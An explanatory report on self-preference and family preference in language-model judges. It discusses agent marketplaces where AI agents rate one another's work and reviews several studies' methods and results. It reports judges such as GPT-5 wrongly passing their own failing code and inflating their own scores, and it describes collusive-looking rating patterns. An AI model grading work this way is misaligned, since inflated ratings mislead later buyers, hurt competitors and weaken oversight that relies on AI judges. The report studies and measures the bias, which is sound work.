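# Self-preference and collusion risk when AI models rate other AI agents' work

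## What does it mean for one AI model to rate another agent's work?

Self-preference is a language model's tendency to favor its own work when evaluating work. Researchers first studied it in benchmarking, where developers use one language model to grade the answers of others. It now also matters in markets, because AI agents have begun to hire other AI agents and leave ratings that later buyers rely on. Many of these agents run on the same few models, so a rating that appears independent may come from the same model that did the work.

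Suppose a small retailer needs a script that merges two customer databases. The retailer's agent searches a marketplace, then hires and pays a coding agent run by another company. It finds the finished script clean and correct, and posts a score of 95 out of 100. Other buyers' agents with similar jobs see the coding agent's average, which includes that score, and hire it too. The retailer and the coding company have never dealt with each other and have no reason to flatter each other, but both built their agents on the same language model. If that model tends to overlook, say, customers who appear in both databases under different spellings, it may well overlook them both when writing the script and when reviewing it.

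The case is invented, but its parts exist. *Crypto Exchange unveils marketplace where AI agents can hire each other* (Ramesh, 2026) describes a marketplace where agents settle small payments automatically and build lasting reputations without human involvement. *Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua and colleagues, 2025) describes a simulated market, built at Microsoft, in which one agent acts for each customer and one for each business. At first, the customer's agent does not know which businesses can do the job or what they charge, and the business's agent does not know the customer's budget. They find out by exchanging messages. Each agent can search, send a message, propose an order, pay, and collect new messages. The agents cannot rate the work, though the design leaves room to add that action.

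### Models, agents, families and lineages

A language model is a program that takes in text and produces more text. Its output depends on its weights (also called parameters), the billions of numbers that its developer adjusted during training. An agent is a product that combines a language model with instructions and tools so that it can carry out tasks for someone. *The Coasean Singularity?* (Shahidi, Rusak and colleagues, 2025), a paper on the economics of agents, describes them as autonomous software that perceives, reasons and acts in digital environments on behalf of a principal, the person or firm that deploys it.

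In *The 2025 AI Agent Index*, Staufer, Feng and colleagues used a stricter test to decide which products to include. A system had to make consequential decisions without constant user input, pursue a high-level goal through several steps, change things in its environment, and handle vague instructions across different tasks. A chatbot that only converses would fail because it changes nothing outside the conversation.

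Most companies that sell agents do not train the underlying model. Shahidi and colleagues distinguish providers such as Anthropic and OpenAI, which build their own foundation models (large general-purpose models that others can adapt), from firms such as Harvey and Sierra, which customize models built by others. Training a foundation model is expensive up front, while the cost of running an agent depends mostly on use, which helps explain why there are many agents and few models. Nearly all of the 30 agents that Staufer and colleagues cataloged at the end of 2025 relied on GPT, Claude or Gemini models. Nine of the 30 let the user choose among models from different providers, so readers can't always tell from an agent's name which model it runs on.

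Two agents that run on the same model can appear unrelated because they have different names, owners, instructions and tools, and neither can open the other's files. When the retailer's agent submits the script for review, the model receives the code and an instruction to assess it, but no record of having written it. The two agents still share the same weights, including whatever habits and gaps training left in them.

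A model family is one developer's series of models, in various sizes and versions. For example, the 27-billion-parameter and 12-billion-parameter versions of Google's Gemma 3 both belong to the Gemma family. Lineage is broader and covers everything a model shares with another by descent, regardless of which company released it.

The simplest kind of descent is fine-tuning, in which a developer continues training an existing model on a narrower set of examples. *Reconstructing LLM Lineage Trees via Fine-Tuning Path Inference* (Ogawa, Yamabe and colleagues, 2026) treats the starting model as a parent and the result as its child. Repeated fine-tuning produces a family tree with a pretrained model at the root, and every other model has exactly one parent. Children inherit weaknesses along with their parent's weights. For instance, an adversarial prompt that works on the parent is more likely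 to work on its children than one developed against an unrelated model.

A model's ancestry doesn't always form a tree. Developers sometimes merge the weights of two or more models, which gives the result several parents. They also use distillation, which means training one model on another's outputs, so a model can pick up habits from a model whose weights it doesn't share. For example, the Chinese company DeepSeek made smaller versions of its R1 model by further training Alibaba's Qwen and Meta's Llama models on R1's outputs. Because these versions carry DeepSeek's name but have weights derived from Qwen and Llama, *TokenPrint* (2026), which presents a method for working out where a model came from, gives them their own lineage groups and ends up with 11 groups from 9 developer families.

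An evaluator can be connected to the work it grades even if it wrote none of it. *Preference Leakage* (2025) examines evaluators that grade "student" models trained on text from a generator model. The generator may be the evaluator itself, a model that learned from the evaluator, or another model in the same family.

Outsiders often cannot check how models are related. Ogawa and colleagues point out that the model-sharing site Hugging Face lets developers name the base model they started from, but the entry is optional and the site has no way to verify it. In *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026) suspect that most models are related to some degree, through distillation or similar training data. They consider how to define and measure that relatedness an open question.

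### How a language model judges work

An LLM evaluator, or judge, is a large language model used to score, rank or check work. According to *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?* (Chen, Wei and colleagues, 2025), developers use evaluators to compare models on benchmarks, supply the reward signal that trains other models, help a model revise its own drafts, and oversee AI systems. Human graders are slower and more expensive. Much of the vocabulary comes from *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023), which examined whether a strong model such as GPT-4 could grade chatbots in place of people.

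In pairwise comparison, the evaluator receives a task and two outputs, and either names the better one or declares a tie. Evaluators often favor an output because of its position, so researchers usually ask twice and swap the order. Chen and colleagues declare an output the winner if it wins both rounds, or wins one and ties the other. If each output wins one round, they record a tie. The number of comparisons grows quickly as outputs are added, because *n* outputs make *n*(*n* − 1)/2 pairs. Ten coding agents make 45 pairs, and a hundred make 4,950.

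The evaluator can instead give a single output a numerical score, a format that Zheng and colleagues call single-answer grading and later papers call direct assessment. This takes only one judgment per output, but it can miss small differences that a side-by-side comparison would catch. Scores also tend to shift when a developer swaps one evaluator for another, so an 80 from one model may not mean the same as an 80 from another.

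In rubric-based evaluation, the evaluator answers yes or no to each criterion on a written list, and the score is the share of criteria satisfied. A criterion can be as plain as "no commas" for a writing task, or it can be a particular test that a program has to pass. Other rubrics leave more to opinion. Pombal and colleagues also use HealthBench, a benchmark for medical chat assistants whose criteria range from factual accuracy to tone of communication. Its criteria have different weights, and some are negative, so an assistant loses points for meeting them.

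A buyer's agent might use all of these formats on a single job. It uses a pairwise comparison to choose between two bids and a rubric to check the delivered script against the order, then gives a direct score when it posts its rating.

### From ratings to a reputation score

A reputation score summarizes past ratings to help others decide whom to hire. The simplest kind is an average shown with the number of ratings. Ethereum's *ERC-8004*, a draft standard for agent registries, lets clients (human or agent) post feedback that anyone can read in roughly that form. *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* (2026), a study of the same standard, describes how prospective clients consult earlier feedback to choose an agent, then add their own after the job is over. Each rating therefore evaluates one job and helps later clients choose an agent.

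A single rating can matter a lot when an agent has few of them. If the coding agent had four ratings with an average of 85, the retailer's 95 raises the average to 87. This moves the coding agent ahead of a competitor with an average of 86, although the competitor's work has not changed.

Buyers rely on these scores because an agent's quality is hard to check in advance. A script may run for months before it loses a customer record, and people often hire a coding agent to avoid reading code. Shahidi and colleagues expect people to have their existing agents interview new ones and run trials, and to use benchmarks and reviews as well. But a trial takes time and money for every candidate, while the reputation score is already available.

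*AgentValve* (2026), a proposal for controlling what buyers' agents may pay, considers an agent that bases its payment decisions on a reputation score alone. This is dangerous because nothing in the reputation system limits how much money the agent can put at risk.

### Self-preference, family preference and collusion

The concern that evaluators might favor themselves dates from 2023, when Zheng and colleagues compared how often each of six models won when people judged the answers and when language models did. They borrowed the term "self-enhancement bias" from social psychology for a judge's possible preference for its own answers. GPT-4's win rate was 10% higher when it judged itself than when people judged it, and Claude-v1's was 25% higher. But these judges also favored some other models, and GPT-3.5 did not favor itself. Because the data were limited and the differences small, the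 researchers could not say whether the bias existed. A cleaner experiment would have rewritten one model's answer in another's style, but they saw no easy way to do that without also changing the answer's quality.

Most later work uses the term self-preference, which does not by itself imply a mistake. A strong coding model that compares its own script with a weaker model's will often pick its own and be right. Chen and colleagues call this legitimate self-preference. Self-preference is harmful when the model favors its own output even though it is worse or wrong. The retailer's script deserved its 95 if it merges every record correctly, and in that case it did no harm for the same model to write and judge the code. But if the script drops customers whose names have two spellings, the score is too high and could mislead buyers.

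Family preference is the extra support an evaluator gives to work by other models in its own family, beyond what evaluators outside the family give to the same work. If a Qwen judge prefers Qwen answers only because they are good, Llama and Gemma judges should like them about as much, and the Qwen judge's preference doesn't count as family preference. Awuni, Achenie and colleagues (2026), in *Who Judges Matters*, separate family preference from self-preference by never letting a model judge its own output.

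Collusion in the ordinary sense requires an agreement, as when two agent owners promise each other perfect scores. In what economists call tacit collusion, there is no agreement, but each party keeps favoring the others because it expects them to do the same. Neither description fits the retailer and the coding company, who have no deal and expect nothing from each other. Yet if many buyers' agents run on the same model as many sellers' agents, their ratings could look much as if they had a deal, with high marks inside the group and lower marks for everyone else. The term "collusive rating pattern" describes such ratings, whatever their cause. Sybil reviewers, which are many reviewer identities controlled by one party, can produce a similar pattern, and telling the causes apart takes further tests.

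In a private benchmark, a biased evaluator mostly misleads the developer who chose it. Even so, Pombal and colleagues warn that developers may trust the wrong system, or may train a model to satisfy its own preferences instead of improving it at the task. But the developer has all the outputs and can have another model or a person regrade them.

Biased ratings are harder to correct in a marketplace, where whoever bought the work rates it and nobody selects the raters. Later buyers may see the 95 without seeing the script or learning which model produced either one. The bias harms people who had no part in the rating, such as the next buyer who gets a faulty script and the competitor who loses the job. A developer who works out which model most buyers' agents run on could also get higher ratings by using that model, even if another one writes better code.

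## How can self-preference be told apart from sound judgment?

A model that keeps choosing its own work may have done the best work. Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues (2026), in *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, had eight language models answer 620 questions from doctors, then had each model rank all eight answers to every question without knowing who wrote them. Claude Opus 5 ranked its own answer above 99.4% of the competing answers, but the other judges also ranked Opus first overall, so its high win rate alone doesn't prove bias. Qwen 3.8 27B, whose answers came last, ranked its own above only 18.8% of the competing answers. That was still higher than the other judges placed them, which Qwen's low win rate alone would not reveal.

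The retailer's rating of 95 has the same problem. To show that the rating is biased, someone has to find out how good the script is, or find a comparison in which the script's quality makes no difference.

### Tasks with an answer key

The first approach works well when there is a known right answer. Chen and colleagues used three tasks that a program can grade: 500 math problems from the MATH500 benchmark, 1,000 multiple-choice questions from the knowledge test MMLU, and the short Python exercises in MBPP+, where a function is correct if it passes its tests. Their 11 judges came from the Qwen2.5, Llama 3 and Gemma 2 families and ranged from 3 billion to 72 billion parameters. Each judge compared its own answers with those of the same seven models, from the tiny Llama-3.2-1B to GPT-4o. Using the same opponents matters because a judge that faces only weak ones has good reason to choose itself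 more often.

To measure the judges' accuracy, the researchers kept only questions where exactly one of the two answers was right. If both are right, a judge can only choose on style, and if both are wrong, there is no correct choice.

Models that solved more problems were also better judges. The correlation between the two skills was 0.80 on math, 0.71 on multiple choice and 0.90 on code, where 1 is a perfect correlation. The better models also chose their own answers more often, and these choices were mostly justified. Qwen2.5-72B chose its own answer in 55% of all its math comparisons. When only one of the two answers was right, about 97% of its votes for its own answer were correct.

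That 97% is less reassuring than it sounds. If a judge and a rival disagreed on 100 questions and the judge's answer was right on 95 of them, the judge could vote for itself every time, without reading anything, and be right 95% of the time. Its votes on the five questions it got wrong are much better evidence of how well it judges.

Chen and colleagues therefore measured harmful self-preference by how often a judge chose its own answer when that answer was wrong and the other model's was right. For Qwen2.5-72B, the rate was 86% on math, 73% on multiple choice and 63% on code. For the much smaller Llama-3.1-8B, it was 30% on math and 48% on multiple choice. Across the 11 judges, stronger models made fewer mistakes but tended to have higher rates of harmful self-preference on math and multiple choice. This pattern was weaker on code.

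The 86% rate at which Qwen2.5-72B chose its own wrong answer is an average that gives each of the seven opponents equal weight. The rate was 100% against five of them, but only about 50% against GPT-4o and Mistral-Small. Most of the five are weak models that can't often have solved a problem Qwen2.5-72B failed, so the 100% rates are probably based on only a few problems.

The multiple-choice results also suggest that more than authorship affects a judge's choice. Qwen2.5-72B always chose its own wrong answer over a right one from Llama-3.2-1B, but did so only 21% of the time when the right answer came from GPT-4o. A small model can pick the right option by luck and explain it badly. A judge that can't work out the answer itself may then choose the one with the better explanation, whoever wrote it.

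Reasoning before the verdict seemed to make models less likely to favor their own wrong answers. With no reasoning, Qwen2.5-32B chose its own wrong math answers 71% of the time. This fell to 56% when it reasoned step by step, and to 35% for a version of the model that DeepSeek had trained to reason at length. On code, the rates were 50%, 30% and 5%. On multiple-choice questions, long reasoning helped barely more than ordinary reasoning.

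### Unearned credit and missed merit

Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, start from a simple definition of bias: how often a judge votes for itself, minus how often its answer deserves to win. They then split it into two parts:

bias = (1 − accuracy) × P(votes for itself when it is worse) − accuracy × (1 − P(votes for itself when it is better))

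Accuracy here is the share of comparisons in which the judge's own answer really is the better one, and P is probability. The first part is undeserved credit the judge gives its own work, and the second is merit in that work that it fails to recognize.

Suppose a judge's own answer is better on 70 questions out of 100. The judge votes for itself with probability 0.9 when its answer is better and 0.5 when it is worse. On average, it will vote for itself 78 times, with 63 of those votes deserved and 15 undeserved. It deserved 70 votes, so its bias is 8 percentage points. The formula gives the same result: 0.3 × 0.5 − 0.7 × 0.1 = 0.15 − 0.07 = 0.08.

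A judge can have no overall bias and still favor its own worse answers, because the votes it wrongly withholds from itself can cancel out the votes it wrongly gives itself. Suppose a judge has the better answer half the time, and votes for itself with probability 0.7 when its answer is better and 0.3 when it is worse. Each kind of error then occurs in 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.15 of comparisons, so its bias is 0.15 − 0.15 = 0, but it still chooses its own answer in three out of ten cases where that answer is worse. Roytburg and colleagues therefore focus on the probability that a judge votes for itself when its answer is worse. Chen and colleagues measured nearly the same thing, but they counted the judge's final verdicts instead of averaging its probabilities.

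### Is the judge biased or just unsure?

Roytburg and colleagues argue that even under this measure, confusion can look like bias. The questions a judge answered wrongly are also the ones that are hard for it, and it may be no better at recognizing a right answer to them than at producing one. They compare the judge to a student who couldn't solve a problem and now meets it again as multiple choice. If the student guesses between their own answer and another, they will choose their own half the time. A judge that guessed on every hard question would likewise show 50% harmful self-preference without favoring its own answers.

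A judge can also repeat a mistake it made when writing its own answer, as the retailer's agent might when it reviews the script. It would then approve another model's answer with the same mistake as readily as its own.

To separate these effects from self-preference, the researchers built a control:

1. They take a question on which the judge's answer was wrong and a reference model's answer was right.
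2. They show the judge both answers, in both orders, and record the average probability of a vote for its own.
3. They find another model that also got this question wrong, which they call a proxy, and put its answer in place of the judge's.
4. They have the judge compare the proxy's wrong answer with the same right answer, and record the probability of a vote for the proxy.
5. They subtract the second probability from the first, and average the differences over all such questions.

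If several models failed the question, the comparison uses their average. A statistical test then checks whether the overall difference is larger than chance would explain.

In another invented case, a judge gives its own wrong answers 60% of its vote and other models' wrong answers 52%. The earlier measure would be 60%. The control subtracts the 52% that the judge would have given to a wrong answer anyway, which leaves 8 percentage points.

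### How much self-preference is left?

Roytburg and colleagues used the control to rerun four earlier studies, with 16 models, nine datasets and 37,448 comparisons. The first was the study by Chen and colleagues. The second, *Beyond the Surface* (2025), extends the answer key to open-ended work by using other models' judgments as a stand-in for true quality. The third, a 2024 experiment by Panickssery, Bowman and Feng, tested whether models recognize and favor their own news summaries. In the fourth, Mahbub and Feng reworded answers to hide who wrote them.

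On average, only about 10% of the measured self-preference remained. The math and multiple-choice results show how much that share varied between models. The "before" columns give the average vote for the judge's own wrong answer, in percent. The "after" columns give that figure minus the average vote for other models' wrong answers, in percentage points.

| Judge | Math, before | Math, after | Multiple choice, before | Multiple choice, after |
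|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 48.1 | −1.5 | 53.9 | 2.8 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 49.7 | 9.4 | 52.8 | 10.3 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 35.7 | −2.8 | 60.0 | 12.9 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 49.1 | 12.4 | 67.6 | 17.1 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 54.1 | 20.0 | 62.0 | 19.3 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 30.6 | −5.1 | 18.7 | −12.6 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 32.9 | −4.7 | 35.5 | 0.3 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 28.3 | −2.1 | 46.8 | 7.3 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 21.4 | −3.8 | 65.4 | 23.3 |
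| Gemma-2-9B | 40.8 | −1.6 | 33.9 | −5.9 |
| Gemma-2-27B | 42.7 | 1.4 | 43.2 | 0.9 |

On math, the scores of seven of the 11 judges fell below zero, although the paper's text counts only five. These judges were slightly more likely to vote for another model's wrong answer than for their own. Qwen2.5-72B gave its own wrong answers 54.1% of its vote and other models' wrong answers about 34%, so its score fell to 20.0 points. On multiple choice, the larger models in each family kept more of their self-preference, and seven of the 11 results remained statistically significant.

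Some of the paper's summary figures measure the size of the effect and others count results, so they can seem to disagree. The headline figure, an 89.6% reduction, is the average relative drop over 50 of the 54 combinations of model and dataset. It appears to leave out four results for GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on news summaries, and including them would raise the average to about 93%. The other main figure, 51%, is the share of results that stayed statistically significant (28 of 54). Both can be true because a small effect can still be significant when there is enough data. Llama-3.1-8B's self-preference on translation fell from 42.4% to 3.1 points, but with 690 examples the remainder was still statistically significant.

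The average drop of 90% also combines very different results from individual models. Llama-3.2-3B goes from 30.6% to −5.1 points on math, which counts as a drop of 117%. Results like this offset those of models that kept much of their bias, such as Qwen2.5-72B, which lost only 63%. *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026) cites the 90% figure as one reason to think that most reported self-preference may come from how researchers measure it. This is fair for the small models, but less so for the large ones, which people are more likely to use as judges.

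The control also changes which models look worst. On code, Qwen2.5-72B had one of the lowest self-preference scores before the control and the highest after it, at 10.3 points. A developer who relied on the uncontrolled scores might have chosen it as one of the fairer judges.

Roytburg and colleagues also retested whether reasoning before the verdict reduces self-preference, and found no consistent benefit. When the models reasoned first, Qwen2.5-14B's self-preference rose from −2.8 to 18.4 points on math, while Llama-3.3-70B's fell from 23.3 to 9.7 on multiple choice. Some of the improvement Chen and colleagues saw may therefore have come from judges making fewer mistakes of every kind.

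The control doesn't make the judges more reliable. Qwen2.5-72B still gave more than half its vote to its own wrong math answers, and the control only changes the explanation for most of those votes. That explanation matters to a developer who wants to fix the judge, because hiding who wrote an answer won't help a judge that can't solve the problem. It matters much less to the next buyer of a faulty script, who gets a misleading rating either way.

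### What the control can miss

The control matches the two wrong answers only roughly, because they can differ in quality. One model may make a slip in the last line of a math problem while another writes nonsense from the start, and a judge could reasonably find the first answer more convincing. The control will overestimate self-preference if the judge's own wrong answers are better than the proxies', and underestimate it if they are worse.

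The news summaries may be an example. GPT-4's self-preference fell from just under 50% to about −20 points, which would mean that it strongly favored other models' inferior summaries over its own. But the other models were newer, including DeepSeek-V3, and their summaries could have been better than GPT-4's. The summaries counted as equal because both had lost to the same reference summary.

Roytburg and colleagues checked the matching in several ways. Judges and their proxies had similar success rates overall, with a correlation of 0.85. Leaving out proxies from the judge's own family barely changed the results. Including those proxies could make a judge's self-preference look smaller than it is, because a judge that also favors its relatives would give their wrong answers extra votes.

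The researchers also tried using only proxies that had given the same wrong final answer as the judge. The overall result held, but some models' scores changed a lot. Averaged over math, code and multiple choice, Llama-3.3-70B's self-preference rose from 4.4 to 13.5 points, while Qwen2.5-72B's fell from 12.8 to 7.9. Both models still favored their own version of a wrong answer over another model's version of it, which is hard to explain by uncertainty alone. But the figure for any one model depends heavily on how the researchers choose the proxies.

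Small samples also make the results for strong models less certain, because these models make few mistakes for researchers to study. The math result for Qwen2.5-72B is based on 20 examples, compared with 144 for Llama-3.2-3B.

The paper also uses the entropy of each judge's votes as evidence that uncertainty lies behind most of the effect. Entropy is 0 when the judge is certain and 1 when it gives each answer 50%. Judges that were uncertain about their own wrong answers were also uncertain about other models' wrong answers, again with a correlation of 0.85. But entropy doesn't measure which answer the judge leans toward. A judge that gives its own wrong answer 60% of its vote and another model's wrong answer 40% has the same entropy in both cases, although it favors itself by 20 points.

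On open-ended tasks, it is again hard to know which answer is better. For general instructions, truthfulness and translation, the answer key was a majority vote of GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 1.5 Flash and DeepSeek-V3. None of the three was among the judges under test, but any preference they shared would count as true quality. They agreed only fairly well, scoring between 0.60 and 0.68 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Roytburg and colleagues recommend that future studies use human labels.

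Most of their judges are also older models from 2024, from the Llama 3, Qwen2.5 and Gemma 2 families. Self-preference tended to grow with size in this group, so the low average may not carry over to the much stronger models of 2026. There is some newer evidence in the other direction, though only for verifiable work. In *Self-Preference Is Weak or Absent in Verifiable Instruction-Following Revision*, Guey and Bougault (2026) tested four models on revising text to meet instructions that a program can check, and found little or no self-preference.

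### When there is no answer key

Much of the work agents sell, such as advice or marketing copy, has no single right answer. To test for self-preference in such work, researchers need a comparison in which differences in quality cancel out.

*Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges* (Yang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) measures self-preference using pairs of equally good answers. GPT-5 Chat and Gemini 2.5 Pro score every answer from 0 to 10, and two answers count as equal if their average scores differ by no more than 0.25. The researchers calculate how often a judge chooses its own answer from such a pair, and subtract how often it chooses a given answer when neither is its own. A choice counts only if the judge makes it again when the order of the answers is swapped, so the rate they subtract is usually below 50%.

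Meituan's LongCat-Flash-Chat chose its own answer in 74% of equal pairs, compared with 43% for other models' answers, a self-preference of 31 points. Claude Sonnet 4.5 chose its own in 19%, compared with 42% for others, a bias of 23 points against itself. A measure that counts only undeserved votes would miss a bias in this direction.

The method's weak point is how it defines "equal" answers. When GPT-5 Chat and Gemini 2.5 Pro scored the same answer, their scores differed by 0.54 on average, more than twice the gap that the researchers treat as no difference. Averaging the two scores removes some of this noise. Three human experts, who grouped answers they found equally good, agreed with the method on about 80% of a deliberately difficult set of pairs. Some of the pairs treated as equal are therefore probably unequal. If a judge's own answers tend to be the better ones in those pairs, its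 sound choices will still look like bias.

Ansari and colleagues don't need equal pairs because they compare how different judges rank the same answer. They take the average rank the other seven judges give an answer and subtract the rank given by the model that wrote it. If the others place the answer fifth on average and its own model places it third, the bias is two places. Because all the judges rank the same answer, a strong model doesn't get a higher bias score just for writing well.

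A model can't rank its own answers higher than first, which limits how much bias ranks can show for models near the top. Opus almost always placed its own answers first, while the others placed them second on average. Its bias of 0.97 places is therefore about as large as it could be, even though GPT-5.6 Sol's was nearly three places.

The method also can't show who is right. If the other seven judges all miss a strength that the answer's own model recognizes, an accurate judgment will count as bias. Doctors could settle the matter for these questions, but Ansari and colleagues had not completed their physician review when they published. The method is hard even to apply in a marketplace, because usually only the buyer rates a job. Someone would have to pay several agents that run on other models to review the same script before anyone could tell whether the retailer's 95 was unusually generous.

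## How strongly do recent models favor their own work?

Most of the judges discussed so far date from 2024, and the figures for newer models differ widely. Pombal and colleagues found that GPT-5 was 20 times as likely to pass its own faulty code as an unrelated model's. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), the report published with Claude Mythos 5.1, reports that the model's leniency toward work labeled as Claude's was 0.1 points out of 10. Much of the difference comes from what each team measured.

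### Checking code against tests

Pombal and colleagues tested whether models favor their own work when they judge it against a rubric's yes-or-no criteria. Twelve models both did the work and judged it: three sizes each of Gemma 3 and Qwen 3, Llama 4 Scout and Maverick, OpenAI's GPT-5 and gpt-oss-120B, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Haiku 4.5.

A program can check every criterion in two of their benchmarks. IFEval has 541 prompts with simple writing instructions. The researchers took 177 recent programming problems, with 5,685 tests, from LiveCodeBench. Each test became a criterion, so the judge had to decide whether the code would pass it.

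For each judge they calculated a ratio:

ratio = (share of its own failures that the judge wrongly passes) ÷ (average share of unrelated models' failures that it wrongly passes)

"Unrelated" models are those outside the judge's own family. If a judge wrongly passes 30% of the criteria its own work fails and 20% of the criteria unrelated models' work fails, its ratio is 1.5. A judge that is equally lenient with its own work and unrelated models' work has a ratio of 1.

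On LiveCodeBench, eight of the 12 judges had ratios clearly above 1. These seven judges cover the range:

| Judge | Accuracy on all tests | Own failures wrongly passed | Unrelated models' failures wrongly passed | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 97% | 38.0% (128 of 337) | 1.9% | 20.2 |
| gpt-oss-120B | 91% | 19.9% (115 of 578) | 3.3% | 6.0 |
| Qwen 3 4B | 67% | 28.8% (532 of 1,849) | 13.0% | 2.2 |
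| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 95% | 29.7% (253 of 853) | 16.6% | 1.8 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 79% | 77.8% (1,629 of 2,095) | 57.9% | 1.3 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 77% | 79.2% (2,300 of 2,905) | 67.8% | 1.2 |
| Qwen 3 235B | 65% | 6.3% (60 of 953) | 7.6% | 0.8 |

GPT-5 has by far the highest ratio and is also the most accurate judge. It catches about 98% of other models' failures, which makes the denominator of its ratio very small. It also writes good code, so it has few failures of its own to miss. It wrongly passed 128 of its own failed tests, while Llama 4 Scout, whose ratio is close to 1, wrongly passed 2,300 of its own.

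A buyer who wants working code is better off with GPT-5 as both author and reviewer than with Scout in both roles, because far fewer faults get through. A competing seller has more reason to worry about the ratio. If GPT-5 and a competing agent each fail 100 tests, a GPT-5 reviewer would miss about 38 of GPT-5's failures and about two of the competitor's.

The ratio also has a maximum, which is lower for more lenient judges. On IFEval, Gemma 3 4B wrongly passed 96% of unrelated models' failures, so its ratio could not have exceeded 1.04 even if it had passed all of its own failures, and the actual ratio was 1.03. A low ratio can therefore mean either that a judge is fair or that it passes nearly everything.

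The ratio also leaves out good work that a judge wrongly fails. Qwen 3 235B's ratio of 0.8 could mean that it is harder on its own work, but is also compatible with no bias. It wrongly passed so few failures that, with an accuracy of only 65%, most of its mistakes must have been rejections of working code.

On IFEval the ratios were much smaller, from 0.98 for Sonnet 4.5 to 1.47 for GPT-5. Only Gemma 3 27B and Qwen 3 235B had ratios clearly above 1. GPT-5's ratio has an uncertainty range of about 0.5 to 2.5 and is based on just 32 failures, seven of which GPT-5 wrongly passed.

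### Are a strong model's mistakes just harder to spot?

GPT-5 may miss its own failures partly because they are hard to spot. About 65% of its failed tests were in code that the 12 judges graded with an average accuracy below 70%, compared with 19% for Gemma 3 4B.

Pombal and colleagues therefore recalculated the ratios within groups of code that were about equally hard to grade. GPT-5's ratio was about 14 or 15 in two of the harder groups and 7 in an easier one. In the easiest group where GPT-5's code had any failures, GPT-5 caught all of them. They also compared how GPT-5 graded its own code with how it graded one other model's at a time, using only tests that both models had failed. This resembles Roytburg and colleagues' control for judge uncertainty, but uses a ratio instead of a difference. The ratio was 5.5 against Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 12.3 against Qwen 3 235B.

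So difficulty probably accounts for a good part of the 20, but a large preference remains. Its size is hard to estimate because each comparison uses only 200 to 250 shared failures. The estimate against Sonnet could be from about 3 to 13.

More reasoning did not reduce self-preference on IFEval. GPT-5's ratio stayed between about 1.5 and 1.7 at every level of reasoning effort. Sonnet 4.5's accuracy rose from 84% to 92% when the researchers set its effort to "low" or above, but its ratio also rose, from 0.98 to about 1.6. Some of that rise may come from the same arithmetic that inflates GPT-5's ratio on code. A judge that gets better at catching other models' failures will have a higher ratio unless it improves equally at catching its own.

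### Does the judging format matter?

The researchers also ran nine of the judges on IFEval using pairwise comparison and direct assessment, with the same criteria each time. Judges applied the rubric either one criterion at a time or all at once.

To compare formats, Pombal and colleagues looked at pairs in which one output satisfied fewer criteria than the other, and counted how often the judge failed to mark that output as the loser. Self-preference was clearly worst in pairwise comparison, and about the same in direct assessment and the rubric formats. They suggest that a judge may find it easier to identify its own output when it sees a rival's next to it. Presenting the criteria one at a time produced slightly more self-preference than presenting them together, perhaps because a failure is easier to excuse when the question is narrow.

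When judges graded one criterion at a time and overrated their own work, they turned a loss into a tie in 88% to 98% of cases and seldom into a win. This suggests that in an agent marketplace, self-preference is riskier when a buyer's agent chooses between two bids than when it checks a delivered script against the order, though IFEval's simple writing instructions are very different from either job.

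### When the criteria are a matter of opinion

HealthBench, a benchmark for medical chat assistants, has 5,000 conversations and 48,562 criteria, many of which no program can check. Pombal and colleagues used the majority vote of five large models, one from each family, as the reference.

GPT-5 again had the highest ratio, but it was only 1.54 here. Llama 4 Maverick had the lowest, at 0.71, which means it judged its own answers more harshly than those of unrelated models. The reference probably makes self-preference look smaller than it is, because each judge, or another model from its family, votes on it. When the researchers removed each judge's own family from the vote, GPT-5's ratio rose to 1.67, and gpt-oss-120B's rose from an apparently neutral 1.00 to 1.26.

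They also calculated how this affects final scores on a 100-point scale. From the score a judge gave a model, they subtracted the reference score and then the judge's average difference across all 12 models, to correct for general leniency. GPT-5 gave itself 4.6 extra points. Gemma 3 4B gave itself 10.9 extra points and marked GPT-5 down by 12.5. The reference scores put GPT-5 about 23 points ahead of Gemma 3 4B, but with Gemma 3 4B as the only judge, the two would have scored about the same.

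Not all of those 10.9 points are self-preference. Several other judges, including both Llama models and two Qwen models, also overrated Gemma 3 4B by 3 to 5 points. A weak judge might bunch all its scores toward the middle, which would raise the scores of poor answers no matter who wrote them. But this bunching can't be the whole explanation, because the two Llama models had even lower reference scores and Gemma 3 4B gave them less than 2 extra points each.

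Judges favored their own work more on some criteria than on others. The researchers estimated how much each type of criterion raised a judge's odds of overrating its own work in particular, where odds are the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't. Compared with criteria that had no topic label, criteria about emergency referrals and global health roughly doubled the odds. Criteria about communication multiplied them by 6.5, but the true figure could be anywhere from barely above 1 to nearly 40. Criteria that take points away for bad behavior raised the odds by only 8%.

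### Ranking the same medical answer

All eight of the newer models that Ansari and colleagues tested favored their own answers. On average, a judge ranked its own answer 1.22 places higher than the other judges did, out of a possible seven.

The average hides a wide spread:

| Judge | Places by which it favored its own answers |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 2.94 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 2.22 |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 1.24 |
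| Claude Opus 5 | 0.97 |
| Qwen 3.5 122B | 0.73 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.68 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.65 |
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 0.32 |

GPT-5.6 Sol ranked its own answers between first and second on average, while the other judges ranked them between fourth and fifth. This matters beyond the experiment because OpenAI's models are the most common judges in medical AI benchmarking, according to a review that Ansari and colleagues cite. Across question subjects, bias ranged from 0.91 places in radiology to 1.54 in family medicine, but chance could explain the difference.

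The judges originally ranked the answers without seeing which model wrote each one. For 200 of the questions, the researchers repeated the ranking with the model's name on every answer. The average bias fell slightly, from 1.24 places to 1.15, so hiding names did not reduce favoritism in this test.

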